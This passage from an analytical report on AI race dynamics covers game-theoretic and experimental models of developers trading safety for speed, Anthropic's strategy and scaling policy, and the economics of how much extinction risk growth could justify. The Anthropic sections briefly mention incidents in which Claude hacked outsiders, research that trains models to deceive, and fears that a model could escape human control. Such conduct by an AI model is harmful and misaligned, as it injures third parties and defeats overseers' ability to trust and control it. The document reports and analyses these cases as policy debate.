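But this is the replacement argument again, with q, the chance of a replacement, set at 100 per cent. Suppose instead that the rival might not deploy if you wait, and that you lose nothing if it doesn't. In the example, your average loss is 200 × q if you wait and 130 if you deploy, so you should wait if q is below 65 per cent. If the loss from a catastrophe were 10,000, you should wait unless you were more than 96.5 per cent sure that the rival would deploy. Once there is any doubt about whether the rival will deploy,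 the size of the catastrophe matters again, and a bigger one is a stronger reason to wait.

In Tan's model, the hero motive can also lead you to deploy a worthless and dangerous AGI just to stop a rival from deploying a slightly more dangerous one. Suppose you think that your AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and your rival's only 70 per cent. If the rival deploys, you expect to lose 300. If you deploy first, you expect to lose 210, even if your AGI is worth nothing. Tan calls this extra incentive to deploy the "saviour premium". It equals D multiplied by the difference between the two safety levels, so it grows with the size of the catastrophe you fear.

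This result may be the most useful for explaining why people who are afraid of AGI build it. If a player is right about its rival's plans and carelessness, deploying first does lower the risk. But both players can believe this about themselves, and the more frightened each one is, the stronger its reason to go first.

### How many firms before racing stops paying?

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race in which any number of firms divide their resources between speed and safety. As more firms enter, each spends a larger share on speed. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for them, but they keep racing. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it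 took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical level. With only a few firms, extra money can make AGI safer, because each firm can spend more on safety as well as speed. A simple limit on computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in a small industry. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain.

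Bueno de Mesquita thinks the model may also explain why executives ask for regulation while spending billions on AI. A rule that binds everyone lets a firm be more careful without losing ground to its rivals, so an executive could want one out of self-interest. This is another reason not to treat such requests as proof of altruism or hypocrisy.

### What happens when people play the race

These models assume that players calculate well. In evolutionary models, simulated players instead copy whichever strategies earn the most. Players in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) have three strategies: always follow safety procedures, always ignore them, or start safely and then copy the rival's last move. Ignoring the procedures makes a developer faster but may cause a setback that wipes out its gains.

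Suppose corner-cutters are 1.5 times as fast as careful developers and a big prize is close. If everyone cuts corners, they collect prizes 1.5 times as often but keep them only if they avoid a setback, so as a group they do better than if everyone were careful when the chance of a setback is below about 33 per cent. But a corner-cutter takes the whole prize from a careful rival, so corner-cutting tends to spread whenever that chance is below about 78 per cent. Between 33 and 78 per cent, the developers would all do better if everyone were careful, but imitation leads them to cut corners. If the prize is a long way off, steady earnings matter more and careful strategies usually spread.

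Han and colleagues conclude that regulation is needed in the middle range and could do harm below it, by delaying the benefits. That conclusion doesn't apply to catastrophe in this report's sense, because they measure welfare by the developers' average gains, and in their model a developer can lose everything while the rest of the world carries on. The public would probably not accept a 30 per cent risk of extinction just because taking it benefited the companies.

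The Anh Han later helped test a similar race on real people. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test. Participants played in pairs. Each ran an imaginary technology company and chose between SAFE and UNSAFE development in every round.

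A safe choice moved a company forward 1 step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also earned more in each round:

| Your choice | If your rival plays safe | If your rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

After five rounds, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from the race. For a winner who had played unsafe in every round, the chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The chance fell in proportion to the share of rounds they had played unsafe.

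Each player has a strong incentive to take slightly more risk than the other. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, two players who are always safe get 59 units each, while two who are always unsafe can expect only about 7. But a player who is unsafe just once against a rival who is always safe finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. The unsafe round adds only 10 percentage points of risk, so that player can expect about 99 units. The rival has the same incentive, and once both act on it, the race is level again and more dangerous.

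Participants played unsafe 58.4 per cent of the time. The figure was 64.0 per cent when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, 55.8 per cent when it was 60, and 56.4 per cent when it was 90. Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, but found no such difference. People's willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task didn't predict their choices. The 10 per cent group played unsafe significantly more often, but the researchers added it months later, and far more of its members came from South Africa.

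The rival's behaviour mattered more. In the simpler versions of the analysis, a rival's unsafe choice more than doubled the odds that a participant would play unsafe in the next round. Falling behind also raised the odds of an unsafe choice in some situations, by about a third for each step behind when both players had just played safe.

The paper's title emphasizes falling behind more than the data justify. The effect was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among people who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, the estimate was in the opposite direction, with those further ahead more likely to play unsafe again. The researchers also looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed. They say the results are associations and don't show that one player's move caused the next.

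The response to a rival's unsafe choice is better supported, and it fits earlier experiments in which people tended to cooperate with those who cooperated and betray those who betrayed them. But the experiment provides little evidence about how people would act if a catastrophe would hit everyone. The loser of the race kept their earnings and ran no risk from the winner's carelessness, so nobody faced the choice in Tan's model. Participants could also earn at most £5 in bonuses, far less than a founder's stake in an AI company.

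### If second place is worth something

The models' most pessimistic results come from three assumptions, each of which could be wrong: that one developer wins nearly everything, that the players know what each outcome is worth, and that they can't make binding agreements.

In Tan's formula, the incentive to go first depends on how much more the winner gets than the loser. If the loser gets half of the prize, neither player gains by going first, and each deploys only if AGI looks worthwhile after accounting for the risk of catastrophe. In the earlier example, the loser would need about 49 per cent of the prize to stop players from deploying before deployment was good for the two of them combined. Tan suggests a windfall clause, an advance agreement to share the profits from AGI.

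A smaller share would still help. The real prize also may not go to one winner, since several companies now sell models of similar ability. People who expect a single winner usually think recursive self-improvement will turn a small lead into a permanent one. *Against racing to AGI* argues that people may overestimate the benefits of winning, and in Tan's model a smaller prize can remove the reason to go first.

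### If nobody has to build it

People often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, meaning that each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 blog post by a philosophy teacher, argues that the description fits only if the risk of catastrophe is low enough. The post also considers the option of nobody building the technology, which Tan leaves out.

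Suppose that winning is worth 1, losing to a rival is worth −1, and a catastrophe is worth −9 to everyone. If the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent and two builders are equally likely to win, your expected payoffs are:

| | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| You pause | 0 | −2.6 |
| You build | −1.0 | −1.8 |

If the rival builds, your best choice is to build too, as in Tan's model. But if the rival pauses, your best choice is to pause, because building alone has a one-in-five chance of killing everyone, including you. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. If both sides build or both pause, neither gains by switching alone, but both prefer the outcome in which both pause. With these values, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when the chance of catastrophe passes 10 per cent, which is the bottom of Amodei's old range.

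Each side can therefore pause without acting against its own interests, but only if it trusts the other to pause too. With the figures in the table, a side does better by pausing if it thinks there is more than about a 44 per cent chance that its rival will. If the chance of catastrophe were only 12 per cent, it would need to be about 81 per cent sure.

The players also have to agree roughly about the danger. If one leader thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent and the other thinks it is 5 per cent, the second would rather build even if the first paused. They may also value winning differently. A commenter on the post points out that with fast progress, an individual decision-maker could live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. Someone who believes that might race at a level of risk that others would find unacceptable.

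Abraham and colleagues reach a related result for two countries choosing between normal and accelerated development. Cooperation becomes more stable when the countries think the risks of going faster outweigh the advantage of being first. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that adding existential risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation. Tan says that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, while he describes a race already under way. That distinction is fair, but a race between companies involves many decisions over several years, and company leaders can reconsider at each one.

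### If promises can bind

A binding agreement would help most teams in the first model. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader's expected payoff is 0.5 and the follower's is 0.3. If both could commit to complete safety, the leader would still win, and the payoffs would double to 1 and 0.6. But if enmity is 1, meaning a team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, the follower gets nothing with or without the agreement. It would have no reason to sign unless it got something else in return, such as a share of the profits or a say in how the winner uses its AI.

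Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one company can credibly commit to going more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. *Against racing to AGI* argues that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race.

A promise to go slowly is hard to make believable, because safety work happens mostly out of sight and a company can quietly cut it. Tan therefore recommends independent audits and monitoring of the computers used for AI. He expects these checks to calm a race in its early stages, when each side can see that the other is years away from AGI. But near the end, a lagging developer could learn from them that its rival is about to win, and might deploy an unsafe system in desperation. Tan would combine monitoring with a guaranteed share of the prize, so that the loser has less reason to panic.

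## 2021 onward: Anthropic and the argument that a safety-minded company should lead

Dario Amodei began his career as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would eventually be the best way to speed up medical research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls that he soon saw serious risks too and faced the "basic, haunting question" of whether to work in the field at all. He must have known about the worst of those risks before he joined, since he had debated the danger from superintelligence in October 2013.

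At OpenAI, Amodei worked mainly on safety. In July 2017 he told an interviewer that the safety team so far consisted of himself and Paul Christiano. Amodei feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and hoped the labs could learn to cooperate. Alexander describes what followed as constant office politics, in which Amodei led a pro-safety faction against Greg Brockman's pro-business one and usually lost. He also says Amodei was anxious to the point of paranoia and kept insisting that OpenAI's work was too dangerous to release. Amodei and several colleagues eventually left, and set up Anthropic in 2021.

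Anthropic's founders had spent years at OpenAI, which Altman and Musk had founded to make AI safer, and had lost many of their arguments there. Anyone defending their decision to start another lab has to explain why it would turn out differently.

### The argument

Anthropic's case, which can be called the safety-minded leader argument, has five premises:

1. Somebody will build AGI fairly soon, whatever any one company does.
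2. Developers differ in how careful they are, and this makes a large difference to the risk.
3. A careful company at or near the front can do safety research that it couldn't do elsewhere.
4. Such a company can also set standards that rivals copy and lawmakers draw on.
5. These gains outweigh the danger the company adds by speeding up the race.

If all five are true, the company lowers the total risk by being at or near the front.

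Amodei claims that Anthropic can make other companies' AI safer as well as its own. This goes further than the replacement argument, which requires only that a founder be safer than whoever would take their place. On this view, the company could do good without winning the race or being the only lab that anyone can trust.

As he had told CNN, Amodei thinks the danger is very low if the industry takes the right path. The essay explains that, to take that path, developers have to train a model carefully, be able to see what is happening inside it, and be willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong.

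Anthropic was less confident that care would be enough when it explained its strategy three years earlier. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sets out three possibilities:

| Scenario | How hard it is to make advanced AI safe | What Anthropic said it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing methods are already largely sufficient | Speed up beneficial uses and help with problems such as misuse |
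| Intermediate | Catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it | Find safe ways to train powerful AI and spread them |
| Pessimistic | Nobody can control a system much more capable than people | Gather evidence, sound the alarm and help to stop development |

The argument works best in the intermediate scenario. In the optimistic one, a careful company can do little to reduce the risk of catastrophe, because the risk is already low. In the pessimistic one, even the most careful lab would cause a disaster if it built a sufficiently advanced system. The company could then help only by persuading everyone to stop, and anything it had done to speed up AI development would only have done harm.

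Anthropic warned that the pessimistic scenario might look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems existed. It therefore said it should always assume it might be in the pessimistic scenario unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise. This demanding standard seems hard to reconcile with building more powerful systems every few months.

### Does the research need the newest models?

Anthropic gave several reasons for doing safety research on frontier models. Some failures appear only in very capable systems, and some safety methods work only on large models. One such method is debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge the answer. Researchers also need to see how their methods hold up as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, nobody is likely to have convincing evidence of it without using them.

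Anthropic says that researchers who want to study a model's internal workings or change how it learns need to develop the model themselves rather than rent access to another company's.

These are good reasons for some safety researchers to work with very capable models, but weaker reasons for a new company to build the most capable one. Anthropic's stated worry was that excessive caution would leave careful researchers with systems "far behind the frontier", but a lab six months behind isn't far behind. Some of the research Anthropic described doesn't need large models. To study deception, for example, it planned to train small models to deceive, because they would be too weak to do much harm. It had also begun to work out the internal mechanisms of small language models.

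Anthropic acknowledged a difficult trade-off. It said it had to make every effort to keep safety-motivated research from speeding up the arrival of dangerous technology. It generally didn't publish research on making models more capable, because it didn't want to speed up progress. But it didn't estimate how much it would speed up progress, or say how much would be too much.

### The race to the top

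The argument also depended on other labs taking some notice of Anthropic's research. Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the 2023 statement, found the statement unpersuasive partly because it didn't discuss why anyone else would use Anthropic's safety work if the company published it.

Amodei has since answered that companies compete for staff, customers and reputation, and that a careful company can use this competition to spread good practices. He calls this the race to the top. Many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. He insists that the race to the top doesn't mean hurrying to build safe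 AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

This plausibly works for practices that job candidates can see and like, such as publishing detailed safety reports. It seems less likely to work for going slowly, because many of the researchers labs compete for want to work on the strongest models and have little reason to reward a company for not building them.

Expensive practices are also hard to spread, as Anthropic's biological safeguards show. These are programs called classifiers, which check users' questions and the model's answers and block anything that might help someone make a weapon. They also block a good deal of legitimate science. In a reply to a critic, reproduced in Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei says that biologists joke about how restrictive the classifiers are and that competitors sometimes sell against Anthropic by advertising more permissive models. But Anthropic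 (2026) says that some companies have introduced similar classifiers, so competition has pushed companies both toward and away from the practice.

Amodei admits there is "a real tension" in the strategy. A company can do more to raise other companies' standards if it is in the lead, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

### How much extra speed would cancel the gains?

Suppose, using invented figures, that the risk of catastrophe would be 20 per cent without the new company. With it, there is a 30 per cent chance that the company builds AGI first, at a risk of 10 per cent, and a 70 per cent chance that a rival does. The total risk is then

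0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × the risk if a rival builds it first

The result depends on what the new company does to its rivals:

| Effect on rivals | Their risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| They copy some of its precautions | 18% | 15.6% |
| None | 20% | 17% |
| They hurry a little | 22% | 18.4% |
| Break-even | 24.3% | 20% |
| They hurry more | 25% | 20.5% |

In this example, the company is twice as safe as its rivals were before it arrived, but it still does more harm than good if competing with it raises their risk by more than about 4.3 percentage points.

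The more likely the company is to win, the more pressure it can add without cancelling the benefit. If it had a 50 per cent chance of arriving first, rivals' risk could rise by 10 points before the benefit disappeared. If it had a 10 per cent chance, their risk could rise by only 1.1 points. This gives a careful company a reason to want to lead. But the harder it tries to lead, the more reason its rivals have to hurry, which may increase the risk if one of them arrives first.

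Racing may also raise the company's own risk. If that risk rose from 10 to 15 per cent, the break-even for rivals would fall to about 22.1 per cent. If the founders were wrong and their company was no safer than the rest, any extra hurry would make things worse.

Nobody knows any of these figures for Anthropic. Even the starting point is uncertain, because it depends on what Amodei and his colleagues would have done if they had not founded the company. They might have made OpenAI more careful by staying, but they had a record of losing arguments there, so the effect would probably have been small.

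### From holding Claude back to setting the pace

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthropic says it prioritized using the model for safety research over releasing it to the public. By March 2023 it had begun releasing Claude, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

Anthropic's decision to hold back its model is good evidence that the founders meant what they said about acceleration. A company that cared only about money or fame would have been tempted to release the model at once, although nobody yet knew how popular a chatbot could be. But the decision didn't prevent a race. If a false rumour about Anthropic did hurry OpenAI into releasing ChatGPT that November, Anthropic helped speed it up simply by existing, even while it held its own model back.

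The founders had also affected the pace of AI progress before they left OpenAI. Several of them developed scaling laws, which predict how much better a model will become with more data and computing power. The same team led the work on GPT-3, which Anthropic describes as arguably the first modern large language model. Others would probably have made these advances eventually, but the founders are partly responsible for how fast AI has progressed.

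Critics have since accused Anthropic's leaders of leading early investors and staff to believe that the company would not push the frontier forward. Whatever its leaders said in private, the company is no longer trying to stay behind. It released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra matched that model on one broad index of capability and trailed it by three points on another (Zvi, in *AI #195*).

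Amodei's best recent example of restraint is Anthropic's delayed release of its first Mythos-class models, which are unusually good at breaking into computer systems. Anthropic had the models in February 2026 but offered them only to selected partners until their general release in June, so that the partners could strengthen their defences. Amodei says that Anthropic probably gave up a significant part of "a several-month model lead" by waiting. That was a real sacrifice, but it also means that Anthropic was several months ahead of everyone else, whereas in 2023 it had justified releasing Claude by pointing out that it was no longer far ahead of public systems.

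Holding back a release also slows the race less than holding back training. Customers couldn't buy the model, but Anthropic could still use it, and rivals who knew about it had a reason to catch up.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy

The strongest evidence for the race to the top is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic published in September 2023. Anthropic promised to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help people make biological weapons. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It also promised to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time.

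Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with such a framework by early 2026. They also say these frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. California's law, for example, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

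Anthropic doesn't deserve all the credit. Holden Karnofsky worked on the idea in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and they pitched it to AI companies. Karnofsky (2026) says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one aim was to try out practices that governments could later require. An outside group like METR might have got some companies to adopt similar policies without Anthropic, but it would probably have been harder if no frontier lab had been willing to go first.

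The policy also changed what Anthropic itself did. Karnofsky, who joined the company full-time in January 2025, believes the policy made Anthropic's models much harder to misuse for biological and chemical weapons than they would otherwise have been. Many teams had to cooperate to install the classifiers, keep their running costs low and deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked. A written requirement helped get busy people to do this work. Anthropic activated these stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, in May 2025.

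He is less sure the effort was well spent. The company also focused on preventing the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and he worries that it neglected more ordinary security as a result. He is unsure whether even the work on misuse deserved such high priority.

### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed the language that had implied it would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptably low. It kept its existing safeguards but turned many of the stricter ones it had planned for future models into recommendations for the whole industry.

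The old pledge had always had exceptions. Williams and Freund explain that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version had a broader exception, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Still, many people thought the company had committed to pausing, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

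Anthropic's main reason for the change was that one company can't control the total risk. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it argued that if it stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It added that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

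There were practical reasons too. Anthropic's leaders thought their models had a reasonable chance of reaching the next danger thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed thieves by then without pausing, possibly for years, or doing something just as drastic. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the consequences would have been so severe.

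The evidence about danger was less clear than Anthropic had hoped. The company activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer show that the risk from biological weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects labs to face this uncertainty for a long time, and thinks a company that paused alone would mostly seem to be raising a false alarm.

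Anthropic's original strategy has a serious problem. In 2023 the company said that if making AI safe proved impossible, its job would be to show this convincingly and sound the alarm. But if a careful company at the frontier can't settle whether its models would help an amateur make a weapon, it may struggle even more to prove that a future model would escape human control.

Williams and Freund criticized the rewrite at first but came to view it more positively. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and thought it better for the company to be honest about that than to leave in place a promise it would break. They also welcomed its new Risk Reports, which cover some models it uses only internally. Their main remaining concerns are that Anthropic largely assesses itself, and that other companies will weaken their commitments without offering anything in return. The second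 concern follows from the race to the top, because companies that copied Anthropic's stricter policy may copy the looser one.

### The promise that remains

Anthropic still says it will delay development in some circumstances. The clearest case has two conditions. Anthropic must have built, or be about to build, a model that could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost or that dramatically speeds up AI progress, and there must be clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Anthropic then promises to wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Since April 2026, Anthropic has also said in the policy that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, without committing to do so.

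Anthropic has promised to be most careful when it is far ahead. This makes sense if a pause by one of several equal competitors would achieve nothing. But the company must then race to gain a large lead before the promise applies, much as Hassabis once hoped to reach the final stage of development early and slow down there. In November 2026 OpenAI was about level with Anthropic, so Anthropic would have struggled to show that no competitor was close.

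Using the earlier figures, suppose that Anthropic keeps racing, which raises its own risk to 15 per cent and its rivals' risk to 22. The total risk is then 19.9 per cent. If Anthropic pauses instead, its own risk stays at 10 per cent, but its chance of arriving first falls to 10 per cent. The total risk rises to 20.8 per cent if its rivals carry on, but falls to 19 per cent if they relax and their risk returns to 20. Anthropic's decision to keep racing is therefore right unless enough rivals would relax in response to a pause.

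Anthropic's official view is that the race to powerful AI is a collective action problem. Karnofsky, who says he is speaking only for himself, writes that he doesn't think of it as a coordination problem and doesn't find it plausible that the rest of the field would match a slowdown. If he is right, a pause would fail, but there also seems to be less reason to hope that rivals will copy Anthropic's most burdensome precautions.

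### The main objections

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi argues that by racing to superintelligence so that it can lead a race to the top on safety, Anthropic encourages other companies to join both races. He thinks this is a poor bargain because even the industry's best safety practices are "woefully inadequate". He also points to Amodei's admission that a company can push others to improve without being in front.

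Anthropic has not been consistent about whether a company must lead to improve safety. After several AI companies signed a White House accord in September 2026, it said that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei later agreed that this comment was one of several things Anthropic could have handled better, according to Zvi. He now says that the race to the top works from behind but is "hugely more effective" at the frontier. That may be true, but it has to be effective enough to make up for speeding up AI development, and he supports his claim with experience rather than measurements. His main answer to this objection is that Anthropic's record supports the strategy as a whole.

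Other critics think the company's commercial interests have gradually changed what it considers safe. Matuschak noticed that Anthropic said nothing about incentives in the 2023 statement, even though its founders, funders and staff would all face enormous pressure to accelerate. In October 2026 the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin listed what he saw as signs of drift, including deals for $500 billion of computing power, a team designing its own chips, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the weaker scaling policy. Calvin also criticised a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed a badly configured test, rather than the model's goals, for incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders. Anthropic later walked the letter back.

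Amodei replied by listing choices that had lost the company money or political support. They included the biological safeguards, the delay to Mythos, supporting California's law when regulation was unpopular, and refusing to sell to companies controlled from China. He regards the computing deals and the chip team as ordinary business, and defends the changes to the scaling policy as necessary flexibility.

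The two lists are compatible, since a company can give up sales for the sake of safety and still spend nearly all its energy on becoming more capable. Amodei's examples, particularly the biological safeguards that annoy paying customers every day, are better evidence of motive than public warnings are. Zvi accepts that the choices were costly and doesn't think any of them was a scheme, but he suspects that circumstances the public can't see forced Anthropic to make several of them. None of the choices rebuts the charge that Anthropic is accelerating AI development, since it made them all while remaining at or near the front of the field.

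Another objection is that any lab can make the same argument. Herbst writes in *The Clause That Can't Fire* (2026) that each chief executive considers himself "the safe pair of hands" and that the labs race mainly because they fear one another. OpenAI's founders thought they would be more careful than Google, and Anthropic's founders thought they would be more careful than OpenAI. The labs can't all be the most careful, and overconfidence makes it hard for founders to tell whether their own lab is.

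Amodei can reply that Anthropic doesn't ask anyone to trust its character, because the race to the top works through practices that others can inspect and copy. That is a fair answer for those practices, but it doesn't cover the most important decisions, which a company makes largely in private, such as whether to train a more powerful model or let one help design its successor.

The deepest disagreement is about whether care is enough to make AI safe. Amodei says he believes AI can be built safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Zvi can't find an explanation of why Amodei believes safe AI is possible, or of how he would discover he was wrong in time to stop.

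### What evidence would help to decide?

Outsiders could check some of these claims. The best evidence on acceleration would be records of how other labs reacted to Anthropic. If emails and release schedules showed that those labs shortened safety tests or brought forward training because of a new version of Claude, the harm from acceleration would be greater than Anthropic admits. The critics would have a weaker case if the labs' plans hardly changed. The story about the rush to release ChatGPT supports the critics, but it dates from 2022 and rests on a rumour about a rumour.

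The number of companies with a safety framework is weak evidence of how much safer they are, because a framework takes little effort to write. Stronger evidence would be rivals adopting a precaution after Anthropic did, even though it slowed them down or lost them customers, and with no law or other outside demand to explain it. Independent testers could also compare the labs' safeguards directly. If Anthropic's models and security were no better than its rivals', the second premise might still be true, but it would no longer support Anthropic.

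The claim about research can also be tested. Someone could go through Anthropic's most useful safety results and ask which of them researchers could have obtained with a year-old model. If they could have obtained most of them that way, the company could have stayed further from the frontier with little loss to safety.

A verifiable pause that made Anthropic lose its competitive position would be the strongest evidence that it puts safety first. In November 2026 the company announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside had seen the original date or could confirm the new one. Evaluators working inside the company could help verify such delays if Anthropic let them see its plans in advance and publish what they found.

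Anthropic could also say what would change its mind. *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI*, a 2023 blog post, asked each lab to name the specific, verifiable observations that would make it strongly consider stopping. Amodei's promise to stop if he no longer believed in safe AI doesn't meet that request, because only he can observe what he believes. A better promise would name a result, such as repeatedly failing to detect deception that researchers had deliberately trained into a model, and let someone outside the company judge whether it had happened.

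## 2021 to 2026: the promise of abundance and how much risk it could justify

Anthropic's case for being at the frontier of AI development depends on the assumption that somebody will build AGI anyway. The abundance argument depends instead on the benefits being large enough to outweigh the risk.

### What the leaders promise

Altman set out his version in a 2021 essay, "Moore's Law for Everything". The title refers to the decades in which computer chips became twice as powerful for the same price about every two years. In passages quoted by the blogger ashurstock, Altman asks readers to imagine housing, education, food and clothing halving in price every two years for decades. At that rate, they would cost about a thirtieth as much after ten years and a thousandth after twenty.

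He didn't expect everyone to benefit automatically. *Moore's Law for Everything*, the opening of which the Lifeboat Foundation reproduces, warns that power will shift from workers to owners, and that without new policies "most people will end up worse off than they are today". He proposed taxing companies and land and sharing out some of the wealth.

Amodei's promise is mainly about health. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that AI would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years (quoted in manton, 2024, *Dario Amodei on powerful AI*). Those years would begin once AI was smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, which he thought could happen by 2026. According to RallyPoint's summary, he expected this progress to cure most diseases and double the human lifespan. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that AI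 could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years.

Amodei has a personal reason to care about speed. His father, Riccardo, died in 2006 after a long struggle with a rare illness that killed half of its patients. Within four years, a new treatment allowed doctors to cure 95 per cent of cases, according to Big Technology (2025). Amodei switched from theoretical physics to biology after his father's death, and turned to AI when he decided that biology was too complicated for human researchers alone. He has also survived an early-stage cancer that he says doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

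This is good evidence that he means what he says about cures, because he changed his career years before he had an AI company to promote. It also shows how much harm a delay of a few years can do, but not how much danger other people should accept to avoid one.

Hassabis's hope of solving intelligence and using it to solve everything else is similar to Amodei's, while Musk talks more about material abundance. How much risk AI's benefits could justify depends a great deal on whether the main benefit is money or longer life.

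### How much risk is extra wealth worth?

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, studied how much risk the promise of abundance could justify in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper published in a journal in 2024. He starts from the familiar idea that an extra dollar matters less the richer you are, and his answer depends heavily on how quickly its value falls.

One common assumption, called logarithmic utility, is that doubling your income always adds the same amount to your well-being, however rich you already are. Logarithmic utility has a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 1. A higher coefficient means that the benefit of each extra dollar falls faster as you get richer. If the coefficient is 2, no amount of money can raise your well-being above a fixed limit.

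We also need to know how good life is now compared with being dead. Jones uses American estimates that put the value of a year of life at about $250,000. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six times what a person consumes in it. If we set today's income at 1 and the value of being dead at 0, a year of life is worth:

logarithmic utility: 6 + ln(income)

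coefficient of 2: 7 − 1/income

Both formulas give 6 at today's income. Now suppose that AI will either kill you at once or make you richer for the rest of a life of normal length. The gamble is worth taking if

(1 − risk of death) × value of a year at the new income > 6

With logarithmic utility and ten times today's income, a year is worth about 8.3, so you should accept a risk of up to 1 − 6/8.3, or 28 per cent. The other cases are:

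| Income if it goes well | Highest acceptable risk, logarithmic utility | Highest acceptable risk, coefficient of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 28% | 13% |
| 100 times today's | 43% | 14% |
| Unlimited | Anything short of certain death | 14% |

The last column hardly changes because a tenfold rise in income already brings 90 per cent of the well-being that money can add. Only the middle column fits Eric Schmidt's claim that the mere possibility of such wealth means we must pursue it. Jones finds that column's last entry unappealing and points out that much of economics uses coefficients above 1.

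The acceptable risk also depends on how much a person already consumes. With a coefficient of 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American should accept a risk of up to 29 per cent in exchange for unlimited income, while someone who consumes 100 times the average should accept only about 0.14 per cent. An AI founder who is already very rich therefore has almost no reason to risk their own life for more spending money, though they might do so for power, fame or a longer life.

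The formula implies that life is worse than death for people living on less than about $5,700 a year, which is plainly false. Jones is probably right that poor people have more to gain from growth, but a curve fitted to average Americans is not a reliable way to estimate what risks the world's poorest people would accept.

### Jones's results

Jones first asks how long people should keep running a hypothetical AI that makes the economy grow by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance of ending the world in each year of use. They should stop when a year of life is worth more than ten times annual consumption, because the expected loss from the 1 per cent risk is then greater than the gain from 10 per cent growth. A year of life starts out worth 6 times annual consumption, and this ratio rises as people get richer.

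With logarithmic utility, it reaches 10 only after consumption has risen 55-fold. That takes 40 years, by which time the accumulated chance of extinction is about 33 per cent. Jones told SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, that he was surprised to find people in this model "willing to take a one-in-three chance of killing everyone". But if the annual risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, they should switch the AI off immediately. With a coefficient of 2 and an annual risk of 1 per cent, they should run it for four and a half years, which would make them 57 per cent richer and carry a 4 per cent risk of extinction.

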